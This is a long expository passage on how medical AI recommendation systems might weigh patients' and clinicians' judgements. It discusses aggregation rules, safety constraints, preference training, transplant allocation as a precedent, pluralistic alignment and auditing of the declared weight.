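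These rules also have drawbacks. The lower-score rule ignores the higher score, so an option scored 0.56 by both groups beats one scored 0.55 by one group and 0.99 by the other. It also lets either group block a recommendation. If a false rumour lowered the community's endorsement of a necessary antibiotic to 0.10, the rule would rank the antibiotic below almost any other option. The rule therefore suits preference-sensitive decisions between safe options, but not disputes about facts.

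A compromise can also be medically unsound. If treatment A takes six months to work, a three-month trial exposes patients to its side effects and ends before they can benefit. Both panels might still endorse the trial because each prefers it to the other's favourite. Before using a rule that rewards compromise, the developer should check that every compromise on the list is a sensible treatment in its own right.

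Panellists may also vote tactically. At λ = 0.5, the weighted sum gives C 0.635 and A 0.60. If patients who find C acceptable but prefer A stop endorsing C, its community score can fall from 0.35 to 0.27, and A then wins. Under the lower-score rule, refusing to endorse B in order to help A would probably fail, because C would come first once B's community score fell below 0.35. No rule removes every incentive of this kind, so panellists should not learn how close the vote is before it ends.

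### Setting a clinical minimum

In the example, a minimum clinicians' score of 0.5 removes A. If the system then recommends the remaining option with the highest community score, it chooses B. If it uses the weighted sum instead, it recommends C when λ is below 0.62 and B when λ is higher.

The level of the minimum can matter as much as the weight. When the system recommends the most popular option that passes, it selects A if the minimum is 0.30 or less, B if it is above 0.30 and up to 0.60, and C if it is above 0.60 and up to 0.92. A hospital could therefore announce that patients choose among the acceptable options and still make the choice for them by setting the minimum at 0.65. With a small panel, a single clinician can also decide whether an option passes, since 13 endorsements out of 25 give 0.52 and 12 give 0.48.

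It also matters why clinicians rejected an option. Suppose 30 of 100 clinicians endorse A, five reject it as unsafe and 65 say its benefit isn't worth the burden. A minimum based on the overall score would exclude A mainly because of a value judgement, which patients have the stronger claim to make. If 50 had called it unsafe, there would be a good case for excluding it. The developer can separate the two cases by counting only safety objections towards the minimum, using the reasons panellists gave on the form. Some exclusions need no vote. The system should not recommend penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, however many people in either group endorse it for her condition.

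These exclusions should be constraints, meaning conditions a recommendation must meet before the system considers its score, rather than large penalties subtracted from the scores of dangerous options. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews systems that learn which actions earn the highest total reward, and warns against representing firm clinical exclusions only as penalties, because the system can violate an exclusion when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

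For example, suppose that a developer sets a penalty of 10 for a fatal drug interaction and multiplies it by the estimated chance of one. An option with a weighted sum of 0.85 and a 2% chance of a fatal interaction drops by 0.20 to 0.65, so the system recommends it over a safe option with 0.62. A penalty of 100 would prevent this, but an option with the same weighted sum and a 0.1% chance of a fatal interaction would drop only to 0.75 and still be recommended. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent that too, but applied to other serious harms it would also rule out drugs such as warfarin, whose risks many patients reasonably accept. A constraint can instead exclude known dangerous combinations without affecting how the system weighs ordinary side effects.

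Limiting the average rate of harm is not enough either. A system that makes 10,000 recommendations can stay within a limit of one dangerous recommendation per 1,000 and still make ten. Zhao notes that such limits may be insufficient when a violation is rare but severe, and suggests checks on individual actions and authority for clinicians to intervene. A check on the finished recommendation also works when the model has learned the wrong thing in training.

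The developer has to decide in advance what happens when no option passes. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that finds research relevant to a clinical case. SCEPTER removes papers below a relevance threshold but always keeps a minimum number, even if they fall below it, so that it has something to work with. That is sensible in a literature search, where the worst result is an irrelevant paper. But a medical recommendation system should never relax its safety limits to fill a list. It should report that it has no suitable recommendation and refer the patient to a clinician.

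SCEPTER's next step is a more useful model. From the claims it finds in the remaining papers, it keeps those that no other claim beats on every criterion, instead of ranking them by one weighted score. Its criteria are relevance, method quality and support in the literature, and do not include patients' endorsement. The same approach would keep A, B and C, provided A passed the safety check. The system could then show all three with both groups' scores and let the patient choose.

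The community could also have a minimum score, which would let patients block advice that most of them find demeaning, such as telling autistic people to stay at home. Requiring 0.4 from the community would exclude C, and requiring 0.5 from both groups would leave only B. But excluding C would hide the guideline treatment from the 35% of the community who endorse it. When an option's community score is low, it is usually better to show the option with a warning and the objections than to remove it.

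Two vetoes remain outside any formula. The patient can refuse whatever the system recommends, and her own clinician can decline to provide a treatment he thinks would harm her. Neither veto depends on λ or should require the panels' agreement.

### Weighting answers to factual questions

When no good study has settled a factual question, such as whether an antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, the developer may have to combine people's opinions. The developer should then weight each opinion by the person's accuracy instead of using λ.

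The best weights follow from the rules of probability under three assumptions. Yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers, each judge is equally accurate whichever is true, and the judges make their errors independently. The answer of a judge who is right with probability p then multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by p / (1 − p). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so each judge's vote should have the weight

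w = log(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by 4, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 80% of the time says yes and three patients who are each right 60% of the time say no. Together, the patients multiply the odds of no by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The pharmacist's factor of 4 is larger, so the probability of yes is 54%. If a fourth patient says no, the patients' factor rises to about 5.1, and the probability of yes falls to 44%.

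Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because her answer is no better than a coin toss. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her no counts as evidence for yes. The developer can estimate accuracy from test questions with known answers, but if the test is short, a panellist who gets all ten questions right would have an infinite weight and outvote everyone else. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each person's record prevents this. The panellist's estimated accuracy then becomes 11/12, and her answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 11.

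The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail. Nicolas de Condorcet, an 18th-century pioneer of social choice theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. But people with the same condition often read the same forums, and clinicians read the same guidelines. If four patients repeat one post that has a 60% chance of being right, they provide only as much evidence as one patient. Their combined factor is then 1.5 instead of 5.1, and the pharmacist's answer should prevail again.

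With large panels, ignoring this produces far too much confidence. Suppose 400 patients, each right 60% of the time, answer a factual question and split 55–45, with 220 saying yes and 180 saying no. The formula multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 for each of the 40 extra votes, giving odds of about 11 million to one. In 2008, hundreds of people with ALS might have agreed that lithium slowed the disease, but most of their confidence would have come from the same small trial.

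A rough correction treats n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as if there were only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 400 patients count as about ten. The true correlation is hard to measure, so the developer should also ask panellists what they based their answers on, and group together those who relied on the same source.

A test with known answers cannot show whose view deserves more weight on questions of value. For example, a patient who would accept two severe bleeds to avoid one stroke is no less accurate than one who would refuse.

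### How preference training hides a rule

A developer who never writes down a formula may still use one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that learns to predict people's judgements, known as the reward model, usually learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y to answer z is

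1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is an answer's score. Each answer gets a single score, whoever did the comparing. If patients and clinicians disagree, the training has to settle the disagreement somehow.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to earlier work by Ernst Zermelo.

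Suppose every patient prefers A to B to C, every clinician has the opposite order, and patients make 30% of the comparisons. A's Borda count is 0.30, B's is 0.50 and C's is 0.70, so training favours C. If patients make more than half of the comparisons, training favours A. The patients' share of the comparisons therefore acts as a community weight, even if the developer sees it only as a matter of cost. A developer who buys ten clinician comparisons for every patient comparison sets this weight at about 0.09.

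The method also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for students on low incomes. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons like these, because they record mild and strong preferences in the same way. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can provide enough information to correct this, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

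Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what can happen when raters apply different standards. In the dataset they used, some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. They tested reward models trained on these ratings with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness ratings. Training on both gave 25.1%, a compromise that the harmlessness raters would probably not have accepted.

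The researchers had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, then judged the answer by the low end. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can flag disagreement even when nobody recorded which standard a rater used. A developer with separate patient and clinician panels has that information and can train a separate model for each group instead.

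In later work, Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace split votes with the majority's answer before training. The result then depends on how many head-to-head comparisons each answer wins, and a group that supplies 45% of the raters could be outvoted in every one. They also describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right order.

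Near-duplicate answers can also change the result. Suppose that 80% of raters are patients who prefer A to B to C, and the other 20% are clinicians who prefer B to C to A. A's Borda count is 0.80 and B's is 0.60. If the developer includes four differently worded versions of C instead of one, B's count rises to 0.84 because every rater prefers B to each version. A's count stays at 0.80, so B comes first even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

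Newer methods try to protect groups explicitly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that limits distortion for every group the developer names in advance, including overlapping groups. Distortion compares the average benefit of the best possible mix of answers with that of the mix a system has learned, in the worst case that fits the data. In tests on people's ratings of coffee and on ratings generated by language models, the method reduced distortion in every group. However, it needs more data as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks, which is a serious obstacle for people with rare diseases.

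### Keeping the weights outside the model

Developers can also use a language model to judge answers, which is cheaper than asking people. If they prompt it to consider both patients and clinicians and give one overall score, the weight given to each group depends on the model and may differ each time.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* using travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people who wanted different things. They wrote 60 plans and made 55 versions of each, changing the presentation but not the content. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for it from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

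The researchers had Gemini state how satisfied each traveller would be and how much weight that traveller should have, so that they could separate the weights from everything else. The weights changed from one version to another even though the travellers and their needs did not. These changes moved a plan's score by an average of 14.4% of the typical spread in scores between versions when there were eight travellers, and by 2.6% when there were two.

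Combining two panels is closest to the two-traveller case, so the drift may be small, but it could still matter in close decisions. With two travellers, the weights typically varied by about 5% of their average, equivalent to 0.025 either side of a weight of 0.50. In the example with A, B and C, a drift from 0.50 to just over 0.53 would change the recommendation from C to A. The more the groups disagree about an option, the more a drift in λ changes its weighted sum. An increase of 0.03 adds 0.018 to A's sum, where the groups' scores are 0.60 apart, but takes only 0.0015 from B's, where they are 0.05 apart.

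Zheng and colleagues propose fixing the weights before the model sees any answer and having the model estimate each person's satisfaction separately. This removes the drift by design, but it did not make scores for two travellers more consistent overall, because most of the variation came from the satisfaction estimates. A travel planner trained with this method produced plans that scored 7.07 for the group's overall satisfaction, compared with 6.50 after training with a single overall judgement. Some of the gain may have come from better satisfaction estimates rather than fixed weights, and nobody has shown that it would carry over to medicine.

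With two panels, the better argument for fixing λ outside the model is that the developer can then state its value. A language model can still predict the community's and the clinicians' scores for cases that neither panel has seen, in separate requests so that one prediction does not influence the other. Ordinary software can then apply the safety exclusions, combine the scores using the declared weight and save every number it used, so that anyone who later questions a recommendation can repeat the calculation.

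## Choosing the weight and justifying it in public

Writing λ into ordinary software makes it easy to find, but someone still has to choose its value and answer for that choice. That could be the developer, the hospital or health service, a joint board of patients and clinicians, or the user. Each has a good claim to the power to choose and could misuse it.

### Who should set it

The developer knows how the system behaves and can test a weight on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it. A single weight also gives patients at different hospitals the same advice. But the developer has a commercial reason to set a low λ to please doctors if hospitals buy the system, or a high λ to please patients if they subscribe to it.

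A developer can also consult patients just for show. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) mention this risk, "participation washing", in *Beyond Predictions*. Yet their method for balancing several groups' preferences accepts synthesised ratings as well as real ones, so a developer could use it without asking any patients. The safeguard is to publish the weight, let the buyer change it, and say how many real people supplied the scores.

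A hospital or health service is responsible for its patients' care and knows local facts that a distant company doesn't, such as how long people wait for a blood test. But it is also tempted to save money. Suppose patients with knee pain favour a cheap exercise class and patients with heart failure favour an expensive drug. The hospital could save money by setting λ high for knee pain and low for heart failure, and find a respectable reason for each. To prevent this, it should explain any difference in λ between conditions before anyone calculates the costs, and treat cost as a separate, visible consideration.

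On a joint board, neither group decides alone how much its own opinion counts. The likely abuse is that one side runs the board, for example if clinicians write the agenda and outnumber the patients, or if a drug company funds the charity that fills the patients' seats. Equal numbers, pay for patients, published votes and the same conflict-of-interest rules for everyone would help. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, go further and propose giving affected groups vetoes and a right of appeal over high-risk AI systems. They concede that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives, and a hospital would face the same difficulty.

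The MARVIN project is an example of sharing power with patients. It began in 2020 with a chatbot that researchers and patients built together to help people with HIV manage their treatment. In *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which patient partners help decide which trade-offs are acceptable, sit on the committees that check the data, and choose questionnaires for testing. They recommend fair pay, shared decision-making power and a log of decisions.

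A pilot trial found the chatbot usable and acceptable, according to *Coconstructing CHAMP, an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Pediatric Infectious Symptoms Management*, a protocol for a related project. That doesn't show that the partnership improved the chatbot's advice. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement*, the plan for later MARVIN chatbots, includes assessing the effect of the partnerships as one of its four objectives.

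The user has the best claim to set λ when the choice affects only her, because she will live with the result. But she may know how much she dreads a stroke and have no idea how much the opinion of 25 cardiologists should count. Many people never change a setting, so whoever picks the default decides for them. The person answering may also be someone else, such as a relative who wants a particular treatment for her. A system can reduce these problems by asking about outcomes instead of λ, checking whether the person answering is the patient, and preventing users from changing the clinical minimum.

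Dividing the job would use the strengths of all four. The joint board could set λ's starting value and permitted range. The hospital would adopt the decision and be accountable for it, the developer would implement and test it, and the user could depart from it when choosing between safe options.

### How the United States weighted lung transplants

The best precedent for setting such weights in public comes from organ transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for sharing donated organs, used to sort lung transplant candidates into categories, such as those inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. It replaced the categories with a single score that gives candidates points for medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, biology that makes a match hard to find, being under 18, having donated an organ, and how easily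 the lungs can reach them.

UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, wanted a model that separated clinical decisions from ethical ones. Clinical data determined each candidate's score on each goal, from 0 to 1. The weight of each goal was a value judgement, and in the summer of 2020 the network asked patients, professionals and the public to help set the weights.

Participants compared the goals two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Software then converted each person's comparisons into weights that add up to 100%. With only two goals, someone who rated the first three times as important as the second would have weights of 75% and 25%. Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 196 people took part, 44% of them professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% patients. The average participant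 spent eight minutes on the exercise.

According to minutes from OPTN (2020), two-thirds of the "patients" had received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for one or had a relative who was. The others were living donors and donors' families. Many of the "patients" lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

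Alcorn combined the answers in two ways. Pooling everyone favoured the hospital professionals, who were the largest group. Giving each of the six groups equal weight cut the patients' share from 31% to 17%, although it looks fairer. Laboratory professionals, who made up 4% of participants, also got 17%. The network never announced a community weight, but its choice of average had much the same effect as setting one.

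A committee of mostly transplant doctors had already done the exercise. It read the community's results and comments, then repeated it. The table compares the committee's two sets of weights with the community's, in which the six groups count equally. The final figures come from a presentation in OPTN (2021).

| Goal | Committee, first round | Community | Committee, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
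| Medical urgency | 27% | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after transplant | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| Under 18 | 26% | 22% | 31% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Past organ donor | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Ease of reaching the patient | 9% | 10% | 6% |

The first column adds up to only 91%, so its figure for biology is probably a misprint for 19%. The committee moved towards the community on survival but away from it on urgency, age, past donation and ease of reaching the patient, so consulting people does not ensure that a committee will be persuaded.

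Before the committee repeated the exercise, staff asked its members to consider why others might disagree, and warned that they might have to explain the benefits of a view they opposed. Members could also change the weights in an interactive tool and watch real candidates move up and down the list. The committee then requested simulations of four sets of weights. The first gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and the second weighted them equally. The third gave 40% of the score to ease of reaching the patient, and the fourth gave 40% to biology.

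*Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) shows that the proposal that followed gave urgency and survival 25% each. This balance was close to the community's view and far from the committee's. The network may have had other reasons for choosing it, since the proposal also measured survival over five years instead of one. Some participants had complained that one year was too short and said that they would have answered differently about longer survival. Their weights for "survival" therefore depended on a definition that later changed.

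### The blood type error

The new system started on 9 March 2023, and the network checked its effects after three months. According to UNOS, the share of lung transplants going to people with type O blood had fallen, which the simulations had not predicted. People with type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can also go to people of any other blood type. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* that the simulations had not screened out incompatible donors and so overstated type O patients' chances.

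The network estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in those three months. A University of Colorado team later put the loss at 138 (Medical Xpress, 2024). After a two-week public consultation, the network changed how many points each blood type earns, effective 27 September 2023. The new points reflect the share of donors likely to be compatible with a candidate (OPTN notice, 2023). A professional society had objected to the consultation's timing and process (OPTN minutes, 2023).

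The public debate about weights could not have caught this mistake, because the fault was in the points that the weights multiplied and in the simulation used to test them. A hospital could make a similar mistake by agreeing on λ = 0.5 after long discussion and then applying it to scores from two panels that had judged different cases. The network found its error quickly because it had planned the three-month check.

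### Where the comparison fails

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the US lung waiting list, surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, and nearly 1,000 people were left waiting, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Every point that moves one candidate up the list moves someone else down, so all candidates need to be ranked by the same weights.

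Medical advice is different because one woman can take warfarin and another can refuse it without either losing anything from the other's choice. A hospital therefore doesn't need a single λ for everyone, and has little reason to impose one on a patient who has said what she wants. The comparison is closer when following the advice uses up something others need, such as a limited number of scans or the effectiveness of antibiotics.

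The lung weights also apply to goals, such as urgency and survival, while λ applies to groups of people. Someone can justify a 25% weight on survival by describing what happens to patients at 15% or 35%. A 60% weight on patients' opinions is harder to justify without going back to the reasons for consulting them, such as who bears the harm and who knows the facts.

### Four conditions for a legitimate decision

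In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set four conditions for a decision to limit health care to be legitimate when reasonable people disagree about it: publicity, relevant reasons, a way to appeal, and enforcement. Suppose a hospital proposes λ = 0.6 for choosing between safe treatments for atrial fibrillation.

Publicity means that patients can find both the weight and the reasons for it. The hospital should also publish the formula, the clinical minimum and a description of both panels, because the meaning of λ = 0.6 depends on them. The transplant network is a good example. *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* (Schmitt, Fox and Messick, 2021) describes how the network published its minutes, survey results and participants' comments, and how its ethics committee released a separate paper for consultation.

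The hospital must justify the weight with reasons that people looking for fair terms would accept as relevant, even if they disagree with the conclusion. For example, it could argue that patients bear the strokes and the bleeds, but not that its users give higher ratings to advice they already agree with. It should also explain the size of the weight, because the claim that patients deserve a voice supports 0.2 as well as it supports 0.6.

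A patient or her doctor should be able to challenge a recommendation, and anyone affected should be able to ask the hospital to reconsider λ when new evidence appears. In lung allocation, a review board can grant a candidate an exception, but the process for changing the rule itself was less clear. The American Society of Transplantation's *Fall 2021 OPTN Public Comment Responses* (2021) asked whether later changes would go through the usual twice-yearly consultation or some other process. A hospital should decide how λ can be changed before it starts using the system.

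Enforcement means making sure the hospital meets the other three conditions. A board that can only advise will struggle to do this, so the hospital's contract with the developer should let the board suspend the weight, and an outside body should be able to inspect the records.

A hospital can meet all four conditions and still choose a poor weight. Daniels and Sabin were also concerned with limits people have to live under, whereas a patient can ignore advice. The conditions therefore matter most where λ determines which options a patient sees, and less where it only reorders a list she can read in full.

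### Showing a board what the weight does

Most people can't say whether λ should be 0.4 or 0.6, but they can judge the results. A weight sweep runs the same cases through the system at many values of λ and records what changes. The table shows an invented sweep for 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation over two years, with each result compared to giving nobody the drug.

| Community weight | Advised to take the drug | Strokes prevented | Extra severe bleeds | Advice most clinicians reject | Advice most of the community rejects |
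|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 600 | 23 | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 700 | 25 | 15 | 200 | 100 |
| Above 0.9 | 800 | 26 | 19 | 300 | 0 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.7 produce the same recommendations, so the board doesn't need to debate which to use. It has only four settings to choose from. Moving from the second row to the third prevents two more strokes and causes three more severe bleeds, and moving to the fourth prevents one more stroke and causes four more bleeds. The members can discuss whether those trade-offs are worth making, and patients on the board can judge that as well as anyone.

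The board should also see a few cases where the advice changes, separate results for groups such as older people, and a second sweep that allows for the panels' margins of error. The second sweep would show whether the boundary at 0.5 could easily be at 0.4 or 0.6.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) give a worked example in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*. They trained a model to predict which Americans would have at least ten medical visits in a year, and measured its fairness to non-White people in two ways. The first measure, which they assigned to healthcare providers, compares the model's predictions for White and non-White people in similar physical health who did need that many visits. The second, which they assigned to public health officials, compares the average predictions for the two groups regardless of need. On both measures, 1 means equal treatment.

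| Setting | Weights (providers / officials) | Providers' measure | Officials' measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-dominant | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.69% |
| Balanced | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.07% |
| Public-health-dominant | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.41% |

Compared with the provider-dominant setting, the balanced setting loses 0.06 on the first measure and gains only 0.01 on the second, so it is the worse choice for anyone who cares about both equally. A board that saw only the names and weights would miss this, because the balanced setting sounds like the fair choice.

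The names are also misleading because nobody asked any providers or officials what they wanted. Rahman and colleagues chose a measure for each group from their reading of earlier work, and call these choices "hypothetical but literature-informed". They assigned patient advocacy groups a measure too, but left it out of the compromise settings. The example shows a board how to read a sweep, but provides no evidence of what providers, officials or patients would choose.

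### Objections to an adjustable weight

One complaint is that a weight such as 0.6 is falsely precise. Lung allocation partly supports this. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists revised weights of 23.61% each for urgency and survival, but nobody measured the public's values to two decimal places. The figure looks like the old 25%, reduced proportionally to make room for another goal. Members of the public had also asked for scores with four or five decimal places so that no two candidates would tie, according to OPTN (2021).

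A transplant network has to break ties because only one person can receive the lungs, but an adviser can tell the patient that two options are about equally good. A hospital can therefore use rough weights, such as one-third, one-half or two-thirds, and report a tie whenever a small change in λ would reverse the order. Any system that combines the two groups' views gives each of them some influence, so a hospital that leaves out the number is still making a judgement about the weights.

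Someone who sees the recommendations before choosing λ can pick the value that produces the answer she wants. If a drug comes first only when λ is above 0.55, a board member with ties to its maker may offer principled-sounding reasons for choosing 0.6. Hiding the results would prevent this, but it would also keep honest members from learning how λ affects the recommendations. It is better to agree beforehand which outcomes the board will consider, replace drug names with letters, choose λ using half of the cases, and check it on the other half. Publishing the results for every value tested then lets outsiders see which values the board rejected and what the system would have recommended under them.

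If users can adjust λ, some will do so until the system recommends what they already wanted. In a preference-sensitive decision this does less harm than it seems to, because they are entitled to choose any of the safe options anyway. The danger is that a user who has tried five settings will believe, and tell their family, that the system recommended their choice. Showing both groups' scores at every setting makes this harder, as does asking users what they value before they see the options. A false belief about what a drug does should not affect the advice at any setting.

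The last objection comes from within the community. Suppose that 95% of people with a condition have a mild form and 5% have a severe one. If 90% of people with the mild form endorse a treatment but only 10% of those with the severe form do, the community score is 0.86, and raising λ pushes the system towards advice that most people with the severe form reject. Those patients might be better off if the system relied more on clinicians' judgements.

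For a patient in such a group, the system should use the group's own score. The developer should also recruit more people from small groups than their share of patients would suggest, because a score based on eight people is mostly chance. Small groups do not always lose, however. Few children are likely to have voted in the lung exercise, yet the community gave more weight to being under 18 than to any other goal. And the blood type error harmed type O patients, who have the most common blood type in the country.

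### Showing more than one view

A system could avoid a fixed weight by showing the patient both scores. For the odds used in the Nova Scotia study, it might show that 74% of patients and 38% of physicians favoured warfarin, along with each group's main reasons. This suits someone with time to think and two or three options, but is less useful to someone who is frightened and wants to know what to do. The developer also has to decide which view to show first, and that order may influence the patient much as a weight would.

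Researchers who work on this problem call it pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms:

- Overton pluralism: the answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the answer follows whichever values the user or developer specifies.
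- Distributional pluralism: over many answers, the system gives each view as often as a chosen population holds it.

An Overton answer about warfarin would explain why some people take it and others refuse. A steerable system would recommend it to a woman who says she fears a stroke above all. A distributional system that matched the Nova Scotia patients would recommend it about 74 times in 100. This would help estimate what a panel would say, but it would be a poor way to advise one person, because the advice she got would depend on chance. The developer would also have to decide how many patients and clinicians to include in the population, which is the same problem as choosing λ.

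In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested all three forms in health. They used a language model to select items about health from existing datasets of survey questions, polls and moral scenarios, which left 18,846 items. People who checked a tenth of these judged about 80% of them to be about health. For the Overton test, each of 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, came with a list of relevant values, and software measured the share of those values that a model's answer covered.

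The researchers compared ordinary answers with those from ModPlural, a method in which several small models, each trained on one community's writing, comment on the situation and a main model combines the comments. They also tried telling the model to reflect different views. This instruction beat ModPlural in all eight models when they used the versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions, but the best result covered only 40.61% of the values.

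The same research group then built EthosAgents, which Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) present in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. For each situation, one model invents six characters, each with a core value, an ethical outlook, a duty, an emotion and a role. Another model writes a comment from each character's point of view. For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the most relevant character. For a distributional answer, it averages the answers the comments lead to.

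Zhong and colleagues report that EthosAgents beat the earlier methods on most models, but they did not compare it with the plain instruction. The table adds that comparison from the VITAL results and shows the share of values covered.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Plain instruction | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.76% | 22.88% | 23.11% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.60% | 40.61% | 30.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.41% | 34.42% | 44.27% |
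| LLaMA3-8B | 18.93% | 27.41% | 25.44% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.35% | 33.04% | 22.32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.29% | 29.43% | 42.73% |
| ChatGPT | 26.70% | 32.22% | 21.14% |

The plain instruction did better than EthosAgents on four of the seven models, and on two of those EthosAgents did worse than an ordinary answer. EthosAgents may have won on only two models, because the paper gives both 42.73% and 25.50% for Qwen2.5-14B in what appears to be the same set-up. EthosAgents did better on the other two forms of pluralism. It was the most accurate method on almost all of the models when asked to follow a particular value, and its spread of answers was the closest to real people's on every model.

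All of these models are old, and newer ones may cover more values. A more lasting weakness of the measure is that an answer can mention a value that did not influence it, as happened in the ValuePrism study. The characters in EthosAgents are also invented. A model can write a comment for a "Public Health Steward", but it may not know what people with lymphoma would say. A developer with real panels could give the main model the panels' reasons instead of the invented comments.

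Zhong and colleagues warn that a user could pick the one view that excuses harmful behaviour, and recommend showing several views together. In medicine, a system should also leave out views based on factual mistakes.

### Following the patient's own values

When a patient can say what she values, a steerable system can use her answer, and λ matters only for what she has not considered. A patient who cannot speak is a harder case. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. Studies suggest that when the medically best treatment is unclear, relatives guess a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance.

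An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would survey thousands of people about such situations and predict a patient's wishes from facts like her age, gender and insurance. This is much like using a community weight of 1, since other people's preferences stand in for hers. The philosopher Stephen John objects that a decision made for her should rest only on reasons she would have accepted. She might have considered her faith or her family when deciding about a feeding tube, but she would hardly have refused one because most women her age do. Jakob Mainz adds that patients may care how others make the decision, for example whether a computer takes part.

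Earp and colleagues propose to meet these objections by training a language model on the patient's own words and choices. The training data could include her emails, social media posts and medical records, as well as questionnaires and choice experiments that she completed while well. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how strong and certain her preferences were. Developers could make it learn more from medical records than from shopping history by using the records more often during training, but somebody would have to choose and justify that weight too.

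Nobody had built or tested such a system when they wrote. Their closest evidence came from models trained on the published work of philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, which imitated their style and arguments. Imitating Dennett's writing doesn't show that a model can predict what he would want in intensive care. The predictor might well be more accurate than relatives who do little better than chance, but researchers would have to show this by comparing its predictions with the choices of patients who can still answer.

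Even an accurate record of someone's views while healthy could mislead. A model trained on a healthy woman's emails might learn her fears about disability but fail to predict how she would adapt to it. People who have lived through the illness could help correct that error, which is a reason to keep the community's view alongside the personal prediction. If the patient recovers enough to speak for herself, her answer should replace both.

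## Auditing whether the declared weight is the one in use

A hospital can publish a community weight of 0.5 and still run a system that almost always favours its clinicians' judgements over the community's. This can happen without anyone lying, because the software may rescale the scores before combining them, a language model may predict the community's scores badly, or the model that writes the final answer may drop the option the formula selected. An auditor's main job is to find out whether the declared weight matches the effective weight, which is the community weight inferred from the system's recommendations.

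### Records

The auditor needs:

- the declared rule, including λ, the formula, any rescaling of scores, the clinical minimum and the hospital's reasons for each;
- the make-up of both panels, including whom the developer invited, who answered and what payments they declared;
- each panellist's raw answers, with the reason for every "no";
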